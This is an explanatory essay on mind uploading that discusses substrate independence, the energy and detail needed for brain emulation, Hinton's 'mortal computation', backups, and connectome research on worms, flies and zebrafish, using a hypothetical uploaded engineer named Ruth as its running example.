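# What "uploaded intelligence" means: substrates, enhancement and power

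## What do people mean by an uploaded mind?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical process in which a mind that began in a brain comes to run on a different physical system, in most accounts a computer. The word "upload" can mean the process or the mind that results from it. Nobody has uploaded a human being. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of consciousness and personal identity, and a smaller number of neuroscientists and engineers treat it as something to build.

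"Uploaded intelligence" is a rarer phrase and has no standard definition. *Uploaded Intelligence (UI)*, a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, defines it as "the theoretical transfer of human consciousness into a digital computational substrate", and adds that the result would preserve the continuity of the original person. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original, and this definition assumes that the answer to both questions is yes. A more useful definition, which leaves both questions open, is that an upload is a mind that came from a brain and now runs on another substrate, where "mind" means whatever remembers, reasons and decides.

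### Substrate and emulation

A substrate is the physical system whose activity carries out a mind's processes. For every human so far, that system is a brain. An upload's substrate would probably be a computer, but the definition doesn't require one. A critic of the idea, writing in The New Atlantis, counts a move into a cloned human body and brain as uploading too. The critic puts the verbs "transfer" and "migrate" in quotation marks and compares the process to migrating a file from one machine to another. The comparison is fair but awkward for enthusiasts, because moving a file between machines usually means copying it and then deleting the original.

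An emulation is a running model that reproduces a brain's causal processes in enough detail to produce the same behaviour and abilities. The model has to be running because a complete brain scan stored on a disk can't remember or decide anything until a machine runs it. The model also has to reproduce the brain's processes, not only their output. A chatbot trained on a dead man's letters might write a convincing new letter, but it isn't an emulation of him because no part of it would correspond to what went on in his head as he wrote.

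The economist Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* gave an early, spare account of how an emulation could be made. Suppose researchers have a good model of each kind of unit in the brain. They take a particular brain apart and identify every unit, its internal state and its connections. Then they connect the unit models in the same arrangement and run them on a computer. If each model is good enough, the whole will respond to inputs much as the original brain did, even if it misses some of the detail. Hanson argues that the researchers could do this with little understanding of how the brain works, much as a clerk can photocopy a contract in a language he can't read. So an upload's makers might create a human-level intelligence without knowing how to improve it.

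### Why anyone thinks a mind could change substrates

Some thermostats contain a coiled strip of two metals, which bends as it cools and closes a switch. Others contain an electronic sensor and a chip. Both kinds turn the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it warms up. They are both thermostats because of how their parts affect each other and the boiler. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different materials can realize the same kind of state.

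Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. To a functionalist, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that in turn causes wincing, distraction and a strong wish for it to stop. In humans, neurons fill that role. On this view, if another material filled the same role, with the same connections to the rest of the mind, whatever was made of it would also be in pain. The material matters only because it has to be able to support this causal organisation.

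A simulation reproduces some properties of the thing it simulates but not others. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, while a simulated computer is a computer. A functionalist therefore has to show that having a mind is like being a computer in this respect, rather than like being wet. Biological theorists deny this, at least for consciousness, which they take to be essentially biological. The case is easier to make for intelligence, because a program that emulates a person doing long division produces a real quotient that anyone can check. Chalmers allows that we could tell from complete knowledge of a system's structure and behaviour whether it was intelligent, but not whether it had any experience.

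An emulation on an ordinary computer would also fail, however good the scan was, if no program could calculate some part of a neuron's behaviour. Chalmers assumes that neurons' behaviour is computable, while advocates tend to be more confident. *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?*, a list of questions and answers from the organisation carboncopies.org, argues that the mind is computable because classical physics adequately describes the brain's workings and such processes are computable. That is a reasonable bet, but the argument supports only the claim that emulation is possible in principle. It leaves open whether a model of neurons and synapses would be enough or whether the model must go down to individual molecules.

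Functionalism implies that the right organisation in another material would have the same mental states, but not that a person can move between machines at will. *Substrate Independence 101*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, criticises the term "substrate independence" for encouraging this misreading. It gives the example of Greg Egan's novels and stories, in which characters send their minds as wireless signals to distant receivers.

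### Three routes

Chalmers describes three ways in which a mind might get from a brain to a computer.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain and cut it into thin layers, which destroys it. They record where the neurons and other relevant components lie in each layer and how they connect. They then load this record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave over time, and run it. The layers show the structure of this particular brain, but frozen neurons don't fire, so the information about how neurons behave would presumably come from general neuroscience. Many people expect destructive uploading to be the first method of uploading to become feasible.

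Gradual uploading replaces the brain a piece at a time. In the most discussed version, a tiny device enters the brain, attaches itself to one neuron and learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place. It may leave the neuron's inputs and outputs where they are and send the processing by radio to a computer. Then it moves to the next neuron. If each replacement behaves just as the original did, the person goes on talking and acting as before throughout. Partway through, though, the mind depends on both a brain and a computer, and a failure in either could wreck it.

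Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact. The same tiny devices could in principle learn how neurons behave without replacing them. The more attractive method would be a scanner outside the head, like functional magnetic resonance imaging but fine enough to record the activity of single neurons and synapses. Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming soon. If nondestructive uploading worked, it would result in two minds with the same past, one biological and one digital.

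The labels in this list can overlap. "Gradual" describes the timing of an upload and "destructive" describes what happens to the original, so a process can be both, as it is in the most famous description of uploading. The alternatives to gradual uploading are instant uploading and delayed uploading, in which the scan is stored before anyone activates it. Chalmers adds reconstructive uploading, which would rebuild a mind from records without needing a brain at the time.

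### From Martin to Koene

The American gerontologist George Martin made what may be the first fairly specific proposal for mind uploading in a short 1971 journal article, "Brief proposal on immortality: an interim solution". The blog post *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (2010) reproduces its central passage. Martin assumed that science would find ways to read out the information in cold-preserved brains into computers far more powerful than human neurons. People would then join a family of "post-somatic" hybrids, part biological and part electrical, who would contribute to culture at rates nobody could yet imagine. A commenter under the post says Arthur C. Clarke had the idea first, and the reply agrees that Clarke was earlier by a few years but says he never tried to go into details. Martin gave few details himself, but he set a pattern by moving within two sentences from leaving the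 brain to outperforming it, as if the second followed from the first.

The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined uploading as a surgical operation. The story was in print by 1986 in *Dualism through Reductionism*, reached a wide audience in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and appears again in an adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans the top few millimetres of brain and writes a program that models them. Surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with the tissue's until the two nearly match. The patient can then press a button that lets the program briefly stand in for the tissue. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the old body dies, but the patient's train of thought has continued without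 a break and the patient sees through new eyes.

The patient then finds a control labeled "speed", which has been set to "slow" to keep the simulation in step with the brain. The patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. The scenario then adds copies, backups on tape, travel by laser beam, and changes to one's own program. The first change is to the onset of boredom, because a thousandfold speedup would otherwise be very dull.

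Moravec told all this as one story because he expected machines to overtake people and wanted people to keep up. He wrote that transplanting a brain into a robot body wouldn't help, because it would leave "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain" as it was. For him, leaving the brain was a means of getting smarter. In his story, though, these are separate steps. When the transfer is complete, the dial still points to "slow" and the patient thinks exactly as fast as before. The patient speeds up only by turning the dial later, and can do that only because somebody left it within reach.

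By the 2010s some of the people who wanted to build uploads had grown tired of the word. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, a co-founder of carboncopies.org, preferred "substrate-independent minds". The organisation's *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* calls "mind uploading" overloaded and separates its meanings. The objective is a substrate-independent mind, which can function on many substrates, as platform-independent code can run on many kinds of computer. Whole brain emulation is one method of achieving this, and the one closest to present neuroscience. "Uploading" is only the transfer from one substrate to another, though some people use the word for storing the data and others for running it. Koene's chapter *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014) describes the objective as making individual minds "independent of a single substrate", which is much more modest than needing no substrate.

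This vocabulary is an improvement, but it covers only the mind's move out of the brain. *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* defines such a mind as one whose functions run "equally well" on different substrates, yet its reasons for wanting one are mostly about running better, with more working memory, faster thought and new senses. Chalmers more carefully describes loading a scanned brain into a computer and "then enhancing the resulting processes", which makes enhancement a separate step, though he too expects the result to be an enhanced system.

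### "She has been uploaded"

Suppose a company freezes the brain of Ruth, a 58-year-old bridge engineer, slices it, scans the slices and runs the resulting emulation on its own server. The emulation answers to Ruth's name, remembers her first bridge and checks load calculations the way Ruth did. (Calling the emulation "she" is a convenience and doesn't settle whether Ruth survived.) The company gives her a simulated office and an email account. Ruth's sister tells a friend that Ruth has been uploaded.

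The sister may mean that Ruth no longer needs her brain, which is true. A mind depends on a substrate if destroying that substrate, and nothing else, would stop the mind running. The company destroyed Ruth's brain and she is still checking loads, so she is independent of the brain, her past substrate. The same would be true if the scan had been harmless. If the original Ruth had walked out of the clinic and died in a car crash a year later, the Ruth on the server would have carried on. She does depend on the server, her present substrate, and will stop running if it burns down and there is no copy elsewhere.

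Or the sister may mean that Ruth can now choose to inspect the system she runs on, change it, maintain it or move herself off it. People who have read Moravec often picture this. But Ruth has an office and an email account, and she can't open the files that make her up or find out which city the server is in. The technicians can open those files whenever they like. *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* says that reimplementing a human mind gives "complete access to its functioning detail", but it is researchers who get that access. *Feasible Mind Uploading* says a mature emulation will eventually need a substrate suited to it, but calls emulation on general-purpose computers convenient because a model's functions are easy to modify there. Only someone with the password can make those modifications.

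Third, she may mean that Ruth is more capable than she was before the scan. Enhancement is a gain over what a mind had before, in speed, number of copies or quality of thought. At first Ruth isn't enhanced. The company runs one copy of her at the speed of her old brain, and she is as good an engineer as she was the week before the scan, with the same blind spot about wind loading. Then a technician sets the emulation to run ten times faster. Between midnight and eight in the morning, Ruth gets through eighty hours of work, or two working weeks. She is now far more productive than she ever was in her body, but she still can't change the speed setting herself.

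We could still say Ruth "has been uploaded" if the company had done things in a different order. It could have given her full control of her own files without changing her speed, so that she could act on her substrate but was not yet any more capable. Or it could have replaced her brain gradually and given her the controls halfway through, when she could adjust the emulated half of her mind but still needed the living half to stay alive.

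Whether Ruth has gained power is a fourth question. Power here means a mind's ability to determine what happens to itself and to the world, and a gain is measured against an earlier state or somebody else. Fast Ruth can outwork every engineer in the city. If she was dying when she signed the contract, she can also do more than if she had died. But when she had a body, she could resign and go home. Now her host, the company that controls the hardware, can pause her, copy her or set her back to "slow" without asking her.

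## Can a mind be free of every substrate?

Substrate independence is the idea that a mind doesn't need the particular physical system it runs on. People use the phrase for three claims. Multiple realizability, applied to a whole mind, means that the same mind could run on different materials, such as neurons or silicon. Portability means that a particular mind can move from one machine to another. Disembodiment means that a mind can exist with no physical system at all. Few advocates of uploading defend disembodiment outright, but people easily start to assume it when they talk about the mind as software.

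### Some substrate, though no particular one

Physicalism is the view that everything about a mind depends entirely on physical things. If that is right, disembodiment is false, because thinking is something a physical system does. A dualist who believes in souls can accept disembodiment but has little use for uploading, since a mind that needs no physical system doesn't need a computer.

Multiple realizability does not support the idea that a mind could exist without any substrate. Two people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces, with actors on a lawn or by post, but if they take away the pieces, the paper and their own memories of the position, there is no game. The philosopher John Haugeland called the ability of formal systems to work in different media "medium independence". *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) quotes him as adding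 that such a system "has to be implemented in something", and that this something must be able to support the system's structure.

Even if a mind could replace any given substrate with another, it wouldn't follow that it could exist without one, just as a person who can skip any given meal can't skip every meal. Being able to move between computers doesn't show that it could, either. The mind needs the old computer at the start, the new one at the end, and a cable, a disk or a radio wave in between, and it isn't running while it is in transit.

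In *Feasible Mind Uploading*, Randal Koene aims for a mind that is independent of any single substrate, which avoids the mistake of supposing that a mind could do without one. Such a mind could always move to another substrate but would still need one to run on. *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* compares such minds to platform-independent code. That code also depends on hardware, because somebody has to compile it for each kind of computer and it does nothing until a computer runs it.

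### Why portability needs its own argument

If functionalism is true, every human mind could run on some other material, but nobody can move one out of a brain. To do that, engineers would need to read the mind's complete state and write it to a machine that could run it. Suppose the company that uploaded Ruth, the bridge engineer, had instead replaced her neurons one at a time with tiny silicon devices that had no data port. Her mind would run on silicon, but the company still couldn't move it because it would have no way to read its state.

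In an essay for the IEET, Franco Cortese warns against reading portability into the term "substrate independence". He also thinks the comparison with software misleads people about the hardware. Ordinary programs move easily because manufacturers make standardised, general-purpose machines, and he doesn't expect anyone to emulate a real person on a machine like that.

Cortese's deeper objection is that sending a mind as a signal would require pausing all its processes, which he compares to temporary brain death. He thinks moving an emulation without such a pause might take a second gradual procedure, in which engineers join the new hardware to the old a bit at a time. It would probably be easier to carry the hardware to a new body, or leave it in place and control the body remotely.

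*What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* raises no such objection to moving a specific mind. The paper and Cortese disagree less than they seem to, because Cortese accepts that whoever emerged from the transfer would function just as the traveller had. He worries about whether the traveller would survive it, which is a question about personal identity. If a mind is whatever remembers, reasons and decides, a mind that pauses, travels and restarts with its memories and abilities intact has moved. So a mind can in principle be moved, if the hardware allows it.

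### The energy bill

Advocates often support multiple realizability with the Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. The thesis is that such a machine can compute anything computable. *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* adds that one Turing machine can implement another. Therefore, if the mind is computable, any general-purpose computer with enough memory could run it.

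The philosopher Paul Thagard points out that a Turing machine has no power supply. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues that real information processing depends on energy, which depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on material substrates too. He grants that this isn't a strict deduction, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

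The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses around 20% of its energy, which is only about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers. That is about the output of a nuclear power station, and 25 million times what the brain uses.

Speed also matters, because recognising a predator helps an animal only if it happens in time. And some materials can't carry out some computations at all. A ball-and-disk integrator finds the area under a curve mechanically, using a ball that rolls on a spinning disk, and nobody can build one out of pebbles. A person could get the same answer by counting pebbles, but that would be a different and much slower computation. Chirimuuta gives the example of a Babbage machine, the gear-driven computer of the nineteenth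 century, which nobody could build big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

Functionalists can reply that Thagard uses "depends on" in a causal sense, where A depends on B if changes in B cause important changes in A. Changing a mind's substrate would certainly change its energy use and probably its speed. Functionalists claim only that it needn't change which mental states the mind has, as long as the causal organisation stays the same. Similarly, a diesel train and an electric train use energy differently but can run the same route. Thagard's premises count against disembodiment, because a mind that uses energy needs some material to supply it, but they don't show that the material has to be neurons.

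This reply is correct but doesn't settle much in practice. An upload that needed its own power station, or took a century to complete a simple task, would be possible, but nobody would pay to run it. Multiple realizability should therefore include the condition that the material can support the mind's organisation at a usable speed and cost. What counts as usable depends on what the mind is doing. Ruth could run at a tenth of normal speed in her simulated office without noticing, provided the office slowed down too. If she telephoned a contractor outside the simulation, she would be too slow to hold a conversation.

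The power required also depends heavily on the machine's design. IBM's TrueNorth chip, one of Thagard's own examples, has a million artificial neurons and draws 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's neuron count would take 86,000 such chips, which would draw about 6 kilowatts, as much as two electric kettles. This isn't an estimate for an emulation, because it ignores the connections between chips and the chip's neurons are far cruder than real ones. But it shows that the power needed for thinking in silicon isn't fixed at half a gigawatt.

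Energy might also matter as part of the mind's organisation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that neurons have to compete for energy, and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. *questioning computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the obvious reply that programmers can simulate competition in software, as they have for decades with genetic algorithms, but later expresses more sympathy for Dennett's idea. An emulation could track each simulated neuron's fuel and make the neuron fire less when the fuel ran low, which would be enough if scarcity matters because of its effect on firing.

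Thagard's case against gradual uploading is stronger. Silicon chips are bigger than the groups of neurons they would replace, work on a different timescale, and need electricity where neurons use glucose. He draws a comparison with the Jarvik artificial heart, which surgeons first implanted in a patient in 1982. Decades later, such hearts still served only as temporary replacements, partly because of problems with power supply. Sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the skull, as Chalmers suggests, would solve the size problem, but the implants would still need power and have to match the neurons' timing. These difficulties apply only to gradual uploading, because a company that slices a frozen brain doesn't have to make chips work alongside living neurons.

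### How much of the brain has to come along?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta develops the worry about resources into a definition. She calls what a system does "practically medium independent" if people could feasibly implement a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material, and if that description accounts for every capacity anyone has observed in the system. "Feasibly" means with resources that humans could reasonably expect to have, which excludes speculative future technologies. A laptop passes this test because a complete account of what it does can ignore nearly everything about what it is made of.

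She argues that the brain probably fails. Artificial neural networks run well on chips, but they leave out the chemical signals between and within neurons, so they reproduce only some of the brain's abilities. They also learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included the molecules might capture everything, but simulating them takes so much computing that it doesn't scale up even to the circuit behind a single mental task.

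Chirimuuta argues that there is unlikely to be a description between the two that is both complete and practical, using the example of signalling with one arm. A digital code with two positions, up and down, gives one bit of information. An analogue code can use every angle the observer can distinguish, so the same arm carries much more information. But the analogue code depends on how an arm moves, so it would be hard to transfer to, say, a candle. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution would have favoured the richer kind of code, which uses as many of the cells' physical properties as possible. If so, a model that omits those properties will also lack some of the brain's abilities.

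Chirimuuta reports a reply from the philosopher Zoe Drayson, who defends the functionalist side. Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, and that no formal system is inherently tied to one material. Chirimuuta answers that this makes the claim empty. Even if the brain does implement a formal system, that is of little interest if the only alternative implementation would need a data centre the size of Asia.

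Both of them can be right, since Drayson is talking about what is possible in principle and Chirimuuta about what anyone could build. Chirimuuta's question matters more for uploading, but her argument doesn't yet answer it. It gives good reason to think that the brain uses a great deal of its chemistry for signalling, but it doesn't establish how much of that chemistry an emulation would need in order to remember Ruth's first bridge and check loads the way Ruth did. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't settled how far a model can simplify, and cites a drastically simplified model of visual cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one. Saving energy also mattered more to an animal that had to find its own food than it would to a company that can buy electricity. If an emulation needed only moderate detail, its cost would be a commercial problem, but if it needed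 every molecule at every synapse, it might always be too expensive. Chirimuuta proposes that researchers estimate how much computing the chemical detail would take. Until somebody does, confidence on either side is premature.

The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) raises a related doubt in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, asking why anyone assumes that digital machines can reproduce a mind. In a chaotic system tiny differences grow quickly, so a computer's rounding errors can soon make a simulation diverge from the real system. But real brains are noisy too, so an emulation of Ruth doesn't have to think exactly what she would have thought at a given moment, as long as it thinks the kind of thing she might have thought. Rounding errors would be a serious problem if they changed the overall pattern of its thinking, for instance by making the emulation reckless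 about safety margins.

### Mortal computation

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for computation that can't outlive the hardware it runs on. A machine that computed this way would be artificial but not easy to copy.

Making digital chips of the same type behave identically takes energy and precision, but it lets any of them run the same program or use the same weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) suggests that machines that learn could instead use low-power analogue hardware, in which no two pieces behave quite alike, and each piece could learn to exploit its own peculiarities. The learning algorithm could find settings that worked without a good model of those peculiarities. But the settings would suit only that piece of hardware,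 so what the machine had learned would be lost when the hardware failed.

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware saves energy when it uses its own physics to do a calculation instead of simulating it digitally. But small manufacturing differences then affect the result, and a network that learns to work around them becomes specialised to one device. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) describes how the knowledge, behaviour and quirks of such a device are lost when it fails.

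A younger machine can acquire some of what a mortal machine knows by learning to mimic its outputs. Hinton's abstract for a lecture in Cambridge, reproduced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". The younger machine would be more like a pupil than an emulation, because it would learn what the older one does without reproducing how it does it.

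Mortal computation is a problem for portability more than for multiple realizability. A mind on mortal hardware could be made entirely of silicon and still be as tied to its hardware as a brain is. If Ruth's company moved her to such hardware to save electricity, it could no longer make useful backups of anything she learned there.

If the brain is mortal hardware, as Hinton's comparison with biology implies, that is also a problem for uploading itself. How big a problem depends on what "mortal computation" means, and Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, identifies two meanings. In the first, it is an ordinary Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows. The functionalist can then answer that the scan needs more detail. If each of Ruth's neurons has its own quirks, the scan has to record them as well as the connections, and the model has to include them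 as extra numbers. This would make scanning harder, perhaps much harder, but the principle would be the same.

"Mortal computation" may instead mean a computation that uses properties of the hardware that no Turing machine has. In that case, a digital computer might be unable to run Ruth, but another artificial device with the right properties might be able to. Kleiner leaves open whether ordinary digital computation could realise this kind of mortal computation.

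Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, takes a harder line. Wang accepts that artificial neurons with exactly the right function are conceivable, but thinks the laws of nature rule them out, because a neuron's role depends on its molecular responses and on the blood vessels and supporting cells around it. A functionalist would put the blood vessels and supporting cells into the model too, and the dispute would then return to Chirimuuta's question of cost. (Kleiner and Wang are mainly interested in consciousness, which needs separate arguments.)

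Hinton doesn't use the idea to argue that only living things can be intelligent. He thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and he said in an interview reported in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that "intelligence isn't just biological".

### Backups and shared disasters

Hinton calls digital models "immortal" because the same model can run again on other hardware. That requires a surviving copy, so an upload's immortality depends on its backups.

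Suppose each machine Ruth might run on has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the machines fail independently, and nobody repairs or replaces one until the year is over. If half of Ruth runs on one machine and half on another, she needs both, so her chance of surviving the year is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, compared with 99% on a single machine. Someone halfway through gradual uploading is in a similar position.

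Suppose instead that each machine runs a full copy of Ruth, the company keeps the copies synchronized, and either copy is enough for her to survive. She is lost only if both machines fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so her chance of surviving the year is 99.99%.

This figure depends heavily on the machines failing independently. Suppose both are in the same building, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of a flood that destroys everything in it. If failures are otherwise independent, Ruth's chance of surviving falls to 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 99.89%. The flood is only a tenth as likely as the failure of a given machine, but it raises her risk of being lost from 0.01% to 0.11%.

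| How Ruth runs | Chance of surviving the year without the flood risk | Chance with the flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 99% | 98.90% |
| Half on each of two machines | 98.01% | 97.91% |
| A full copy on each of two machines | 99.99% | 99.89% |
| A full copy on each of three machines | 99.9999% | 99.90% |

A third copy in the same building hardly helps, because the flood would destroy that one too. Moving the second copy to another city would help far more. Even then, a faulty software update or a decision by the company that owns the copies could wipe out both.

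When two machines run full copies of Ruth in step, she doesn't depend on either one individually, because destroying only that machine wouldn't stop her running. But she still needs at least one of the two, so she isn't free of machines altogether.

A stored backup protects Ruth less well than another running copy would. If her only server burns down and the backup is on a disk in a cupboard, she stops running. She starts again only if somebody finds the disk, has a suitable machine and decides to use it. The restored Ruth, whether or not she is the same person, will remember nothing that happened after the backup was made.

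## When is a mind independent of the substrate it came from?

A mind is independent of the brain it came from if it would keep running, with its abilities and memories, if that brain were destroyed. Ruth's brain is gone and she still checks loads, so she is independent of it. We can apply this test without destroying a brain, just as an engineer can work out whether a bridge's deck hangs from a cable without cutting the cable.

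### Four cases

An emulation can also pass the test while its original is still alive, even if the two stay in contact. If the company had scanned Ruth harmlessly and copied her new memories to the emulation every night, her death would have stopped the updates, but the emulation would have kept everything it already had.

Gradual replacement is harder to classify. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, discusses a story by the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a man called Jack, who gets cochlear implants, then implants for vision and memory, and finally replaces his whole brain with electronics. Kurzweil and Hauskeller ask whether he is still Jack at the end, which is a question about personal identity. Whether his mind is independent of his brain is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the remaining tissue does anything that the devices can't. After the first implants,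 Jack no longer needs his ears to hear, but he needs his brain for everything else. Halfway through, he has lost half his brain and still depends on the rest, because the devices alone would run at best half a mind. If the devices could do all the brain's work, he would be independent of his brain even if the surgeons had left the old neurons in place as a spare.

A scan on a disk fails the test because it contains no running mind that could carry on. Hauskeller considers the idea that a mind is like the novel *Ulysses*, which survives the loss of any one copy. He objects that a book needs a reader, by which he means that a mind needs a self. More practically, a stored scan needs a machine to run it and a model of what each neuron does. The essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* treats scanning a particular brain and making the result function as two largely separate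 problems. It compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which do nothing without the network that uses them.

The last case is an emulation that works only because someone keeps correcting it against the living brain. Research on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, shows how this might happen. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a 2024 project that trained neural networks on recordings from 284 of these worms. Given a worm's recent brain activity, the best networks could predict about the next 20 seconds. With a fresh recording every 20 seconds, the program could follow a living worm for hours, but if the worm died, the program's forecasts would soon be worthless. The report estimates that forecasts of about two minutes would take recordings from 8,400 worms.

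An emulation of Ruth would also drift from the original once the company stopped correcting it, but as with rounding errors, drift alone needn't matter. The emulation fails the test only if it loses abilities or memories when the corrections stop, for example by forgetting how to check a load. It doesn't matter how much the engineers corrected it while building it, provided they can now disconnect the brain.

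### What an upload inherits

An upload can stop needing a brain and still keep everything the brain gave it, much as someone who moves from Glasgow to Toronto keeps a Glasgow accent. Ruth on the server would still get hungry at one o'clock, although she no longer needed to eat. She would reach for her reading glasses, dislike being interrupted and worry about her knees on the stairs.

A more accurate emulation would include more of this. Hauskeller quotes two enthusiasts, Paul and Cox, who imagine a virtual being that is "free, always free, of physical pain". Uploading alone wouldn't give Ruth that freedom, because a faithful emulation of a brain with back pain would behave as if its back hurt. Somebody would have to edit the emulation afterwards and decide what else to change.

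An upload would also be modeled on a brain adapted to having a body. Brains constantly send commands to muscles and receive signals about the results, and people deprived of sensation or movement can lose some normal functions. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore discuss whether an emulation needs a body, which could be robotic or simulated. They leave open whether that body would have to resemble the original.

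An emulation that needs a body can run without its original one if a simulated body sends the right signals. People with severe spinal injuries lose movement and feeling in most of their bodies, but they can still reason, talk and remember, and their friends still recognise them. This suggests that a fairly crude substitute might be enough for intelligence. The evidence is limited, though, because paralysed people's brains still get hormones from a living body, and they can usually still see, hear and move their faces.

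### Does the body hold part of the mind?

Some critics of uploading make the stronger objection that much of a person is in the rest of the body, or in molecular detail that no scan could capture. A fever, a bad meal or a cold bath changes how people think. If everything in the body affects the mind, a scan of the brain's wiring leaves out most of what makes Ruth think as she does. A complete scan would have to record the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could do without destroying what they were measuring.

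The best reply is that whatever keeps Ruth recognisably the same from Monday to Tuesday must survive small disturbances. If her office warms up by a degree or someone opens a dusty file, a huge number of molecules in her body move differently, and she is still Ruth. So what keeps her the same can't depend on the exact motion of each molecule. For the same reason, engineers can copy what a computer chip does without mapping its atoms.

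One extra degree in Ruth's brain, unlike in her office, would make her feverish and change her thinking, but she would still remember her first bridge when the fever passed. The fever would change how her mind runs without changing what it has stored. An emulation would need to respond to a simulated fever roughly as Ruth would, which is much easier than copying every molecule the fever disturbs.

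This reply is limited, though, because a robust detail can still be small. A single letter of someone's DNA, for example, is a molecular detail that normally lasts a lifetime. The mix of proteins at a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, might similarly be small, fairly stable and essential to a memory. So the argument from robustness gives us reason to think that the relevant details last long enough to measure, but not that they are big enough to measure easily. It therefore doesn't answer Chirimuuta's worry about the resources that chemical detail would require.

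If some of Ruth's memories were stored elsewhere in her body, her past substrate would include more than her brain, and the company would have to scan those parts too. Some transplant patients are said to have acquired their donors' tastes, but these stories are anecdotal and a poor reason to scan more than Ruth's brain.

### What researchers have captured so far

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers usually make one by slicing preserved tissue, much as a destructive upload would begin, and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Connectomes show only structure, so researchers also record the activity of living neurons.

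This table shows how far both had got by autumn 2025, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, several times | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80%, roughly once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Most of the brain, but without reliably separating single cells |
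| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million, just over 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples in clinical settings |

The worm shows how little a connectome can do by itself. Researchers published its first nearly complete wiring map in 1986, but Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* says that more than 25 years of attempts at simulation have had little success, though it is more hopeful about today's technology. One of the best recent models, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. It connects 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. The model covers only this one kind of behaviour and fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

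Researchers have got much further with the fruit fly. The FlyWire project mapped about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in the brain of an adult female, which took 33 person-years of proofreading. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The researchers fitted only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-tasting neurons drove a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

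They then stimulated or silenced particular neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mostly involving feeding and grooming. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that for some circuits the wiring does much of the work. But feeding and grooming are circuits that biologists already understood well. The model also has no body, and its neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 survey, and the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website discloses that he owns shares in a company called Eon Systems.)

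Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of the brain. ZAPBench, a 2025 dataset, contains two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in one fish, whose head was fixed in place while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. A program trained on this recording predicts the brain's activity a short time ahead, without any information about the wiring. In autumn 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome (the wiring map) of the same fish in about a year. It would be valuable because researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of one animal.

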